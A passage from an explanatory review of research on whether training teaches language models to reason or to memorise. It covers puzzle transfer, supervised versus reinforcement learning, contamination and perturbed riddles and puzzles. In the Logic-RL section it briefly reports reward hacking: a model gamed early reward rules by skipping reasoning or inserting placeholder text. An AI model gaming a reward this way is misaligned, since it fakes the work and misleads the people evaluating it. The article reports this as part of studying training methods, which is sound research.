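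The zeros are less informative than the 81%. The models also failed on River Crossing at the sizes they had trained on, so they had learned no solution whose transfer to larger sizes could be tested. In Checkers Jumping, they solved only puzzles that began in the goal position. In the Tower of Hanoi, the best model solved only one puzzle, which had one disk. Mannem and colleagues argue that a direct mapping from one position to the next cannot represent the recursive solution to that puzzle. But the best next position depends only on the current one and the goal, and a table of about 12,000 entries would cover every move in their collection. As with SimpleLogic, the models' difficulty was in learning the solution rather than representing it. They had very little to learn from, since the collection has only 42 Tower of Hanoi puzzles, of sizes 1 to 7, and a fifth of those were reserved for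 testing.

GPT-2 did much worse than T5 on Block World, scoring 24.55% at the sizes used in training and 0% at larger ones. Mannem and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2 reading from left to right, which meant it processed the current position before it reached the goal, whereas T5 could process both together. Putting the goal first might have helped GPT-2, but they don't report testing this.

Pretraining made the largest difference. T5 solved no Block World puzzles when the researchers trained it from random weights, and none when it had only been pretrained. When it was pretrained and then fine-tuned on the puzzles, it solved 97.27% at the training sizes and 81% at larger sizes. A model's failure after training from scratch therefore doesn't reliably show what the same network can learn after pretraining.

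## Fine-tuning on reasoning data and testing on other tasks

Pretraining helps a model so much that when the model later succeeds after fine-tuning, it is hard to tell whether fine-tuning taught it a method or brought out an ability it already had. Researchers therefore fine-tune a pretrained model on one kind of problem and test it on another. A model that has only memorized solutions should improve only on problems very similar to those in its fine-tuning data.

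### Memorising and generalising at once

In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two non-reasoning models, Meta's Llama3-8B and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, on knights-and-knaves puzzles with two to eight islanders. Some runs used worked solutions and others only the answers. The researchers then altered the training puzzles, for example by replacing one islander's statement, so that the answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same.

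Their memorisation score combines two quantities:

$$\text{LiMem} = \text{Acc} \times (1 - \text{CR}).$$

Acc is the share of the original puzzles that the model solves. CR, the consistency ratio, is the share of those solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. If a model solves 900 of 1,000 puzzles and still solves 540 of them after the change, Acc is 0.9, CR is 0.6 and the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. This means the model solved 360 of the 1,000 puzzles only in their original form.

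Scores on the training puzzles with eight islanders reached about 0.5. A solver that had memorised nothing would also score above zero, because it would sometimes solve a puzzle and then slip on the changed version. But if it solves each puzzle, original or changed, with the same probability $p$, and its slips are independent, its expected score is $p(1-p)$. That is at most 0.25, so such slips can't account for a score of 0.5.

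The same models also improved on puzzles they had never seen. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini solved almost no puzzles with eight islanders when asked for the answer directly. After training on 10,000 such puzzles with answers but no worked steps, it solved 52% of new ones. Random guessing would solve about one in 256, and there are far too many possible puzzles for the model to have stored every answer. Llama3-8B, trained the same way on puzzles with eight islanders, solved 87% of puzzles with three.

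Memorising and generalising grew together during training, though the score tends to obscure this. Suppose the model in the example had earlier solved only 300 of the 1,000 puzzles, and still solved 90 of those after the change. Its CR would have been 0.3 and its memorisation score 0.21. By the end of training its CR has doubled, but its memorisation score has also risen because it solves many more of the original puzzles. Xie and colleagues observed this pattern in Llama3-8B.

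One change to the puzzles, saying that knights lie and knaves tell the truth, brought the models' accuracy close to zero. One would expect this from a solver that ignored the new definition, since it would get every islander backwards. The researchers suggest that the models associate knights with honesty. Another explanation is that the definition was the same in every training puzzle, so a model could get full marks without using it.

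Llama3-8B improved even when every answer it was trained on misidentified at least one islander. Xie and colleagues think the model may have learned from the parts that were right. But on average more than half the identities were wrong, because they chose the number of errors at random, from one up to the whole group. Some of the gain may have come from practice in giving complete answers in the expected form. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when all the training answers were wrong, but it did when trained on worked solutions with their steps shuffled. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a similar experiment in which training on ten examples with corrupted content raised reasoning scores substantially. A higher score after fine-tuning is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that a model has learned any logic.

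### From island puzzles to mathematics contests

In *Logic-RL*, a different group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning on the same kind of puzzle. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series on fewer than 5,000 puzzles with three to seven islanders. A response earned 1 point for the correct format and lost 1 for a wrong one. It also earned 2 points for a right answer, lost 1.5 for a wrong one, and lost 2 if the scoring program could not read the answer.

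The model exploited early versions of this reward by skipping the reasoning, repeating the question, or writing a phrase such as "thinking process here" where the reasoning belonged. After the team tightened the format rules, responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000, and the model checked its work and tried alternatives more often. Average accuracy across all puzzle sizes rose from 19% to 89%. On puzzles with eight islanders, a size not included in training, it rose from 1% to 67%.

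The model also improved on mathematics contests, scoring 125% higher on AIME problems from 2021 to 2024 and 38% higher on the easier AMC. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% on the AIME would count as 125%. The researchers take the improvement as a sign of "abstract problem-solving schemata" rather than pattern matching within one domain.

Island puzzles contain no geometry or number theory, so the model must have learned the mathematics it used in earlier training. The puzzles could have taught it to work for longer, try cases and check the result. These habits are useful on almost any problem, and a model that has them is doing more than retrieving island puzzles. But the experiment measured only final answers, so it cannot show that the steps in the model's mathematics became more valid.

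### Imitation against reinforcement learning

Logic-RL also compared its method with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and found that the fine-tuned model memorised more and generalised less. The best-known version of this claim is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They asked an 11-billion-parameter Llama model to make 24 from four playing cards, using each card once. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test.

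Given a 2, a 3, a 4 and a king, the model could make 24 in training with 10 + 2 + 3 × 4, because the king counted as 10. In the test the king counted as 13, so that expression would give 27 and the model needed something like 13 + 3 + 2 × 4. The other task was to follow directions through a city. The model trained with compass directions and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. Both tasks came in a text version and a version with images.

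| Task under the changed rule | At the start | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

The navigation figures count individual steps, not whole routes. Imitation made the model worse on all four tests and reinforcement learning made it better. But "generalizes" overstates the card game result, since the model still failed about 85% of the time under the new rule after reinforcement learning.

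Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the collapse and then looked for its cause. In one task, Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained models to answer "up", "down", "left" or "right", then told them to use 1, 2, 3 and 4 instead. Accuracy fell to nearly zero. In a "fake" version of the test, the prompt still asked for numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The models did almost as well as on the original task, which showed that they were still choosing good moves but answering in the old words.

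The instructions had been identical in every training example, so the models had learned to ignore them. This may also be why the fine-tuned models failed when knights became liars. When Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and defined those words in each prompt, the models learned to follow command names they had never seen. Training on answers alone still failed on larger grids and extra boxes. Adding worked steps helped a lot on those harder versions, and with both changes, imitation matched or beat reinforcement learning.

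Two details limit what that result shows about imitation. The worked steps came from a model that had gone through reinforcement learning on the same tasks. And once the command names vary in training, a switch to new names is a familiar kind of change.

The length of training also matters. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long traces. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but had gained little in other subjects, and it had become worse at following instructions. After eight passes, it had improved on all of these. For the same number of training steps, going through 2,500 examples eight times gave 59.9% on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, while going through 20,000 examples once gave 46.8%. Repeating examples should encourage memorising,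 so this result agrees with the finding on island puzzles that memorising and generalising can increase together.

Ren and colleagues also varied the content of the training data. In Countdown, an arithmetic game, the player combines given numbers to reach a target.

| Training data for Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% |
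| Mathematics, full traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% |
| Same mathematics, final summaries only | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% |
| Countdown, full traces | 41.7% | 43.8% | 53.0% |

Fine-tuning on traces from Countdown, a simple game, improved contest mathematics far more than fine-tuning on tidy solutions to real mathematics problems. The traces seem to have helped because they show the trying, checking and backtracking that the tidy solutions leave out. But this habit helps only a model that already knows enough mathematics to apply it. The same traces raised the AIME score of InternLM2.5-20B, a larger model with much weaker mathematics, only from 1.7% to 2.3%.

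Most comparisons also give imitation far less data. Reinforcement learning might use eight attempts at each question, while the imitating model is trained on one correct solution. Logic-RL kept only the shortest correct one. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve tasks from other areas. Reinforcement learning raised the average score on these tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. Imitation did worse than reinforcement learning with one solution per question, came close with 39,000 correct solutions, and matched it when the researchers added some 98,000 attempts with wrong final answers. Imitation did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the attempts came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10% from Qwen3-14B.

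This suggests that the advantage of reinforcement learning comes largely from the examples it produces, and that another model can gain much of that advantage by training on them. It does not make reinforcement learning unnecessary, because most of the examples in the winning mixture came from it.

Some of the measured transfer is not reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2% before training and 45.7% after reinforcement learning. After imitating one Qwen3-14B solution per question, it scored 1.1%. Blind guessing would give about 10%, so the model probably did not finish its answers or did not give them in a form the grading program could read. Averages that include such tests therefore measure both whether a model gives a readable answer and how well it reasons.

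### One attempt or several hundred

If training mostly brings out what a model can already do, the untrained model should sometimes do it too. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. They generate $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the chance that a random selection of $k$ would include at least one of those:

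$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

Suppose a test has ten problems. A base model has a 5% chance of solving each of them on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, the model has a 90% chance on six of the problems and no chance on the other four. With one attempt per problem, the trained model averages 54% and the base model 5%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves over 99% of the problems and the trained model solves 60%. The base model overtakes the trained model at about 18 attempts.

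Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, found crossovers like this in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. They concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find solutions more reliably but narrows the range of problems it can solve. This fits how the training works, because the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt at it fails. Imitating a stronger model's traces, by contrast, widened the range.

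Base models may get some AIME answers right by luck, because the answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and 256 blind guesses have a 23% chance of including the right one. Wen and colleagues (2025) therefore counted an answer only if the reasoning was also correct, as judged by another language model, and found that the reinforcement-trained models stayed ahead. Luck can't explain all the successes, though, because Yue and colleagues read some of the base models' traces on hard problems and found valid solutions, and guessing doesn't produce working programs.

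Another reply is that the training runs were too short and too narrow. *ProRL* (2025), from Nvidia, describes a much longer run on more varied tasks, including logic puzzles. The 1.5-billion-parameter model it produced solved some kinds of problem that its starting model had failed at on every attempt. Yue and colleagues' finding is therefore better read as describing common training runs in 2025 than as showing a limit of the method.

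Even where the crossover is real, it does not show that the base model reasons as well as the trained one, because someone has to pick the valid solution out of hundreds of bad ones, and the base model cannot reliably do so. The crossover instead supports Kambhampati's description of the training as compiling reasoning into retrieval.

### Combining skills the model already has

*OMEGA* (2025), a set of computer-generated mathematics problems, separates three ways a test can go beyond the training data. Exploratory generalisation means using a familiar method on a more complex problem, such as an island with eight inhabitants after practice with three. Compositional generalisation means combining methods that the model learned separately. Transformative generalisation means replacing a familiar method that no longer works, or takes far too long, with an unusual one.

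OMEGA trained Qwen models by reinforcement learning and found that they improved clearly on exploratory problems, only a little on compositional ones, and hardly at all on transformative ones. Most of the successes with logic puzzles are exploratory, including the step in Logic-RL from puzzles with seven islanders to puzzles with eight.

Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, got a better result on composition. They taught an 8-billion-parameter Llama model a set of functions with meaningless names that transform strings of letters, then trained it with reinforcement learning on problems that applied one function to the output of another. The model learned to handle pairs it had not practised and longer chains of functions. Fine-tuning on correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect. Learning to combine string functions also made the model better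 at combining operations in a different task, if it already knew the individual operations.

The two results are compatible because the training differed. The OMEGA models were trained on each skill separately, and the combination appeared only in the test, whereas Yuan and colleagues rewarded their model for combining functions. When they rewarded only single functions, the model did not learn to combine them. Composition seems to be a separate skill, which a model can learn and then apply to new material but does not acquire just by learning the parts. The experiment also suggests that DataAlchemy's models could not shift letters twice in a row partly because they were trained by imitation.

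### Deduction, logic puzzles and coloured grids

Studies from 2026 test which kinds of reasoning data transfer best. Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on abstract exercises in deduction, induction or abduction (inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation). For deduction, the models had to find truth values that satisfy a logical formula. For induction, they had to continue number sequences, and for abduction, they had to work backwards from a goal to the facts that would make it true. The test tasks were in ordinary language and included detective stories, logic problems and checking claims from Twitter and Wikipedia.

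Deduction transferred best, with gains of up to 14.6 points on these tests. But the averages were close together. These are the best results for each kind of exercise, over four ways of modifying the model:

| Training exercises | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 58.70% | 70.14% |
| Induction | 57.58% | 69.49% |
| Abduction | 56.79% | 69.34% |
| All three mixed | 56.07% | 69.04% |

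The 0.65-point gap between deduction and induction on Qwen3-8B is too small to support a strong conclusion, especially since only one exercise represents each kind of reasoning. Training on one kind of reasoning also did not always give the best results on tasks that use it. Models trained on abduction did worse on the detective stories, which call for abduction, than models trained on deduction.

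The best averages in the table for deduction came from training on traces from Llama-3.3-70B, which solved only 33% of the deduction exercises in the test set. Cao and colleagues did not remove traces with wrong answers, so if the training exercises were about as hard, roughly two-thirds of the traces that produced the best transfer ended in a wrong answer. As with shuffled steps and wrong island answers, the models must have learned something other than correct logic.

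Training on deduction may teach a model to stick to the premises. A logic problem in the test set contains a false statement about where Antarctica is. Before training, Qwen3-8B corrected the statement from its own knowledge and got the problem wrong. After training on deduction, it wrote that it had to "take the premises as given, even if they might be factually wrong", and got the problem right. Deduction requires accepting the premises, which people often fail to do. But the researchers picked this example to illustrate their point and do not report how often the change occurred.

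Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling the Scaling Logic*, worked with a much wider range of puzzles. They had AI agents write programs that generate logic puzzles and check the answers, and expanded 400 types of puzzle into 953. They then trained the base version of Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on several mixtures of data. The following figures are averages over five mathematics tests after 240 training steps:

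| Training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 17.1% |
| Logic puzzles | 28.4% |
| Past AIME problems | 32.6% |
| Past AIME problems and logic puzzles | 38.0% |
| The same, plus ARC-AGI puzzles | 28.9% |

Adding logic puzzles to mathematics raised the average by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on when in training the researchers measured it. Also adding ARC-AGI puzzles, which involve inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids, left the model 3.7 to 5.0 points below the one trained on mathematics alone. Liu and colleagues think that ARC-AGI rewards going quickly from input to output and so discourages step-by-step work, and the model's responses did become shorter. The puzzles are also largely visual, which may make them a poor match for mathematics. Because the number of training steps was fixed, each grid puzzle also took the place of another problem.

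Training on logic puzzles alone produced almost three-quarters of the gain that came from training on mathematics. Puzzles are unlikely to teach that much mathematics. Much of the gain from both kinds of data probably came from making the model more likely to work through a problem at length using knowledge it already had.

### Contaminated tests and meaningless rewards

Many of these experiments use Qwen models, which respond unusually to training with rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its score on MATH-500, a standard set of contest problems, by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Rewarding wrong answers also raised the score. Random rewards and rewards for wrong answers did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo models.

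A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so it can't have taught the model any. The researchers traced part of the effect to a rule in the training algorithm that limits the size of each update and tends to strengthen whatever the model already does most. This model often reasons by writing Python code, which it cannot run, and it did better with code than without. Training of any kind made it write code more often. In the Logic-RL work, Xie and colleagues had rejected this model as a starting point partly because it kept producing code that broke their format rules.

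Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, also found evidence of contamination. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 question, and it completed more than half of the questions word for word. It could not do this for problems published after its release. When they generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, training on them led to steady improvement only when the rewards were correct.

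This weakens the evidence from Qwen2.5 on older contests, including Logic-RL's gains on the AIME and some of the pass@k results. A base model that has seen the answer to a problem may well produce it at least once in 256 attempts, which would make its abilities look broader than they are. This doesn't affect the results on freshly generated puzzles, since no stored answer could help with them. Three of the five tests Liu and colleagues used come from contests held in 2025, shortly before Qwen3 was released, so contamination there is less likely but still possible.

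### What other groups have reproduced

Different groups have now found several kinds of transfer in more than one model.

| Kind of transfer | Models that showed it | Exceptions and conditions |
|---|---|---|
| To larger puzzles of the same kind | Llama3-8B, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy usually falls as the puzzles grow |
| To new names or card values | Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Needs reinforcement learning or varied prompts |
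| From puzzles or games to mathematics | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B | Almost absent in InternLM2.5-20B |
| From mathematics to science and other subjects | Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-14B, InternLM2.5-20B | Needs long training or many examples |
| To new combinations of known skills | Llama-3.1-8B | Needs rewards for combining; weak in OMEGA's Qwen models |

The evidence is strongest for transfer to larger puzzles, because it appears in several model families and on problems that were certainly new. Three groups have reported transfer from puzzles to mathematics, but the clear gains are all in Qwen models. No group has reported substantial transfer to problems that require abandoning a practised method.

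Nearly all the models in these experiments have between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most have 7 or 8 billion. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of GPT-4o-mini. The gains may also shrink once a model has had thorough reasoning training. When Liu and colleagues trained the version of Qwen3-8B that already had such training on their logic puzzles, its average on the five mathematics tests rose only from 68.1% to 69.8%.

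## Familiar puzzles with changed conditions

Outsiders cannot search a commercial model's training data, but they can make a controlled change to a problem the model has almost certainly seen and check whether the answer changes as it should. The most informative of these perturbation tests keep most of the wording but change the premises so that the right answer is different. A model that deduces its answer should follow the new premises, while one that matches patterns should tend to give the answer to the famous original, as the fine-tuned models seemed to do when knights were made to lie.

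Other tests change the numbers or the wording but keep the logic the same. Their results are harder to interpret, because a lower score may only mean that the new version is harder to read.

Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues at Apple made the method well known with their 2024 paper GSM-Symbolic. They turned problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems, into templates, then filled in new numbers or added irrelevant details. Both changes lowered the scores of common models of the time.

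### Alice's brother

Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*, argue that GSM-Symbolic did not show strong models breaking down, since GPT-4o performed well with the new numbers. They found much larger failures with an easier problem that they first released in May 2024: "Alice has $N$ brothers and $M$ sisters. How many sisters does her brother have?" The answer is $M + 1$, because Alice is also his sister.

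The researchers used four pairs of numbers, none above 7. GPT-4 was right almost every time with one pair and wrong almost every time with another. They ran each version 60 times, so the standard error of a success rate is at most 6.5 points, and luck can't explain the difference. Averaged over all four pairs, GPT-4o scored 59%, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most other models stayed below 40%, and many never answered correctly. Models often gave plausible, confident explanations for their wrong answers.

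To find out whether the models lacked some basic skill, the researchers kept the opening sentence and changed the question. With 3 brothers and 4 sisters, the questions and answers are:

| Question | Answer | Skill needed |
|---|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | 3 | Family relations |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | 7 | Addition |
| How many girls are there in total? | 5 | Counting Alice as a girl |
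| How many sisters does Alice's brother have? | 5 | Seeing the family from the brother's side |

Models that had failed on the original problem did well on the three control questions, and their accuracy no longer varied much with the pair of numbers used. The models could therefore read the problem, add, and count Alice among the girls, but they failed when they had to combine these skills from the brother's point of view.

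Approximate retrieval explains the swings better than the template or procedure hypothesis does, because irrelevant details of a question can affect which text the model reconstructs. A model with a fixed template, such as "the number of sisters is the number in the text", would fail with every pair of numbers, while one with a general procedure would always succeed. However, four pairs of numbers are too few to tell which details matter, and Nezhurina and colleagues name this lack of variety as a key limitation.

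They then tested reasoning models. The original problem had been public for some time, so they used a version about male and female friends and two harder ones about relatives and colleagues. Averaged over all three, large models without reasoning training scored below 20%, most reasoning models with 32 billion parameters scored between 30% and 60%, and OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70% with only small swings. The scores on the friends problem had little to do with the models' results in contest mathematics:

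| Model | AIME 2024 | Friends problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 79.8% | 58.8% |
| R1-Distilled-Qwen-32B | 72.6% | 0.3% |
| s1.1-32B | 64.7% | 69.8% |
| o1-mini | 63.6% | 52.9% |

A model that solves most AIME problems but almost never solves this one is hard to call a general reasoner. However, the near-zero score probably reflects something peculiar to that model, such as a consistent misreading of the question, because s1.1, which is the same size and also learned by imitating R1's traces, solved the problem 70% of the time. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025.

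### Chameleons and football fans

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) took 97 well-known puzzles and made small edits that removed the difficulty. They call the results "unpuzzles". Unlike the problem about Alice's brother, each unpuzzle has a famous original that could mislead a model.

One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

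The solution uses an invariant, a quantity that no meeting can change. When a purple chameleon meets a yellow one, both numbers fall by 1, so the difference between them stays the same. When a purple one meets a maroon one, the purple number falls by 1 and the yellow number rises by 2, so the difference between purple and yellow changes by 3. A meeting of yellow and maroon also changes it by 3. The remainder when this difference is divided by 3 therefore never changes, and the same is true of the other two pairs of colours. If all the chameleons became one colour, the other two numbers would both be 0, and so would their difference. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none is divisible by 3, so the chameleons can't all become one colour.

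The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The answer is yes, and finding it doesn't require an invariant, because each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 such meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon.

Malek and colleagues also moved the unpuzzle to a new setting. There are 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two different clubs meet, both switch to the third. Each Spurs fan can meet a different Arsenal fan, after which all 111 fans support Chelsea.

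The football version needs exactly the same idea as the easy chameleon version. A model that can't find the idea should fail on both. A model that solves the football version but says that the chameleons can never match is able to do the logic, so its mistake must come from the resemblance to the famous puzzle. The researchers made this comparison for 64 puzzles whose answers were easy to check:

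| Model | Original puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a new setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in the comparison did better in the new setting, so recall of the originals caused some of the failures. The effect is modest for the reasoning models, though, with o3 gaining 5 points (about three puzzles) and o1 gaining 9 (about six). Two of the tested models, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, also drafted the new settings, which may have made the wording unusually clear to language models.

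Recall of the wording also doesn't explain many of the failures, because o3 still failed on a fifth of the unpuzzles and o1 on two-fifths when the settings were new. The models may have recognised some of the old puzzles despite the new settings, or the answers may have been less obvious than the researchers intended.

The content of the wrong solutions is better evidence of pattern matching, because careless slips would rarely produce a complete solution to a different puzzle. Malek and colleagues read o1's solutions to all 97 unpuzzles and found material that belonged to the original puzzle in 38 of them. In 22, o1 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and got the wrong answer. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 34 and 20.

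Some correct answers also came from the old solution. On the easy chameleon puzzle, o1 worked out an invariant, found that it did not rule out an all-maroon island, and concluded that the chameleons could all turn maroon. The conclusion is true, but an invariant that allows the all-maroon state doesn't prove that the chameleons can reach it. Pairing purple chameleons with yellow ones does prove it, but o1's answer left this step out.

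### Riddles with the trick removed

In a well-known riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday. The explanation is that Friday is his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, June 2026) changes the riddle so that he rides out on Monday, which is simply three days after Friday. The researchers made 30 pairs of original and altered riddles, gave them to nine models ten times each, and tested 100 adults on the same material.

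| Solver | Genuine riddles | Riddles with the trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| Average of nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

About 91% of the models' mistakes on the altered riddles came from looking for a trick that was no longer there. The scoring accepted unintended answers if they made sense, so the answer that the horse was called Friday could still count as correct if the explanation fitted a Monday departure.

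Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each reproduced 43% of the riddles almost exactly. The more closely a model reproduced a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version, as approximate retrieval predicts. But Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 and still solved most of the altered ones. Evidently, a model can memorize a riddle without always giving the memorized answer to a similarly worded one.

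The experiment provides little evidence about reasoning models, because the prompt asked for an answer with a one-sentence explanation and Fascendini and colleagues report that no model used its thinking mode. But they explicitly turned that mode off only for Qwen3.5 and left the other models on default settings, so Gemini 3.1 Pro may have scored better because of hidden reasoning.

One item in the answer key is also doubtful, though a single item can't account for a gap of 34 points. In the original children's riddle, the listener hears "Railroad Crossing, look out for the cars" and is asked to spell "that" without any R's. The trick is that the word to spell is "that" itself. The altered version rules out T's instead. The key lists "no" as the literal answer because "that" contains a T, but this answer still depends on the original trick.

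The human results partly answer the objection that people fall for the same traps. People looked for a trick in only 12% of the altered riddles, compared with 50% for the models. But the comparison favours people, because the models often had a remembered answer to resist and the participants did not. Few participants knew the riddles, and the researchers excluded eight answers from those who did.

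People who remember the original well do make such mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, even though they know the ark was Noah's. A fairer experiment would first teach people the 30 riddles, then test them on the altered versions weeks later.

### Questions in disguise

Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, did the reverse of removing a trick: they changed the wording and tried to keep the answer. Their February 2026 collection, LogiQAte, has 1,108 questions of four kinds. Two undergraduates scored close to 99% on both the plain and the disguised versions. These are the scores of two OpenAI reasoning models without worked examples in the prompt, using the harder disguise for family relations:

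| Task | GPT-5, plain | GPT-5, disguised | o4-mini, plain | o4-mini, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 98% | 56% | 92% | 68% |
| Family relations | 52% | 45% | 69% | 41% |
| Number series | 77% | 60% | 60% | 57% |
| Directions | 64% | 44% | 62% | 45% |

GPT-5's formal logic score fell 42 points, which is striking because validity does not depend on wording. But some of the rewritten sentences differ in meaning from the originals. For example, "Humans are mammals" becomes a denial of the claim that if any non-animal exists, some human is not a mammal.

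In textbook logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. The new sentence therefore means that all humans are mammals and that something is not an animal. In the family puzzles, "brother" can become "sister-in-law's husband", but a man's sister-in-law may be his wife's sister, whose husband is not his brother.

Other disguises add work. A walk of 5 km north and 3 km east becomes six stages, with detours that cancel out. A solver with a sound but error-prone procedure would also do worse on the longer walk. In the number series, the researchers replaced numbers with planet names, sums of character codes, or MD5 hashes, which are random-looking strings of 32 characters. Nobody can recover a number from its hash by logic alone, so this part tests recall, and a model that recognises the hash of 4 has most likely memorised it.

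GPT-5's explanations suggest that it misread complicated sentences more than it relied on remembered answers. In one logic question, selling a million copies was enough to put a game in the top ten, but GPT-5 treated this as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. In a directions puzzle, two people set off in opposite directions, but GPT-5 had them both walk north. The drop in GPT-5's logic score was smaller when Borah and colleagues asked it to reason step by step (from 82% to 61%), mainly because it did worse on the plain questions.

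*How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (June 2026) reports a similar comparison on newer models. Nearly all the models did almost perfectly on famous probability paradoxes, but their accuracy fell by more than 20% on average when the researchers disguised the paradoxes. The models that did worst, including GLM 5 and Qwen 3.5 Flash, were running without a chain of thought. One item altered the Monty Hall problem, in which a game-show contestant does better by switching doors, so that the opposite answer was correct. The researchers suggest that a model relying on superficial similarities may still give the original answer.

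### The missing option

Multiple-choice tests allow a simpler change. In *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026) replaced the right option with "None of the other answers", which then became the right choice. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and the options are now Sydney, Melbourne, Perth and "None of the other answers". Someone who knows that the capital is Canberra can still answer correctly, but someone who picks the city they most associate with "capital of Australia" will probably choose Sydney.

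They tested 16 models and published the results in IEEE Access. Accuracy fell by 10% to 93%, and several large models did worse than random guessing. Recent models with reasoning training lost much less accuracy, but a model's size didn't reliably predict how much it lost. Accuracy fell more on MMLU, a public test, than on a private set of exam questions, which suggests that the models had seen some of the MMLU questions.

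Random guessing doesn't explain scores below chance, because with four options it would be right about a quarter of the time. The models may have chosen a familiar wrong option. They may also have learned that "none of the other answers" is seldom correct, and avoided it even after ruling out the rest. Replacing a wrong option with the same phrase would show how strongly a model avoids it when the result doesn't depend on recall.

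### When the habit is formal logic

In the altered riddles, models read too much into a plain question. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) describes an October 2026 experiment in which reasoning models did the opposite, though this may not be a mistake. The Keio University team started with a few examples of each of ten patterns of argument, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash generate more, and selected 20 short arguments per pattern. The models had to judge whether each conclusion followed. For some patterns, textbook logic and everyday judgement give different answers.

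| Argument | Textbook logic | Everyday judgement |
|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Follows | Follows |
| 2 + 2 does not equal 5. So if 2 + 2 equals 5, there is a blue car outside. | Follows | Does not follow |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Follows | Does not follow |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | Does not follow | Follows |

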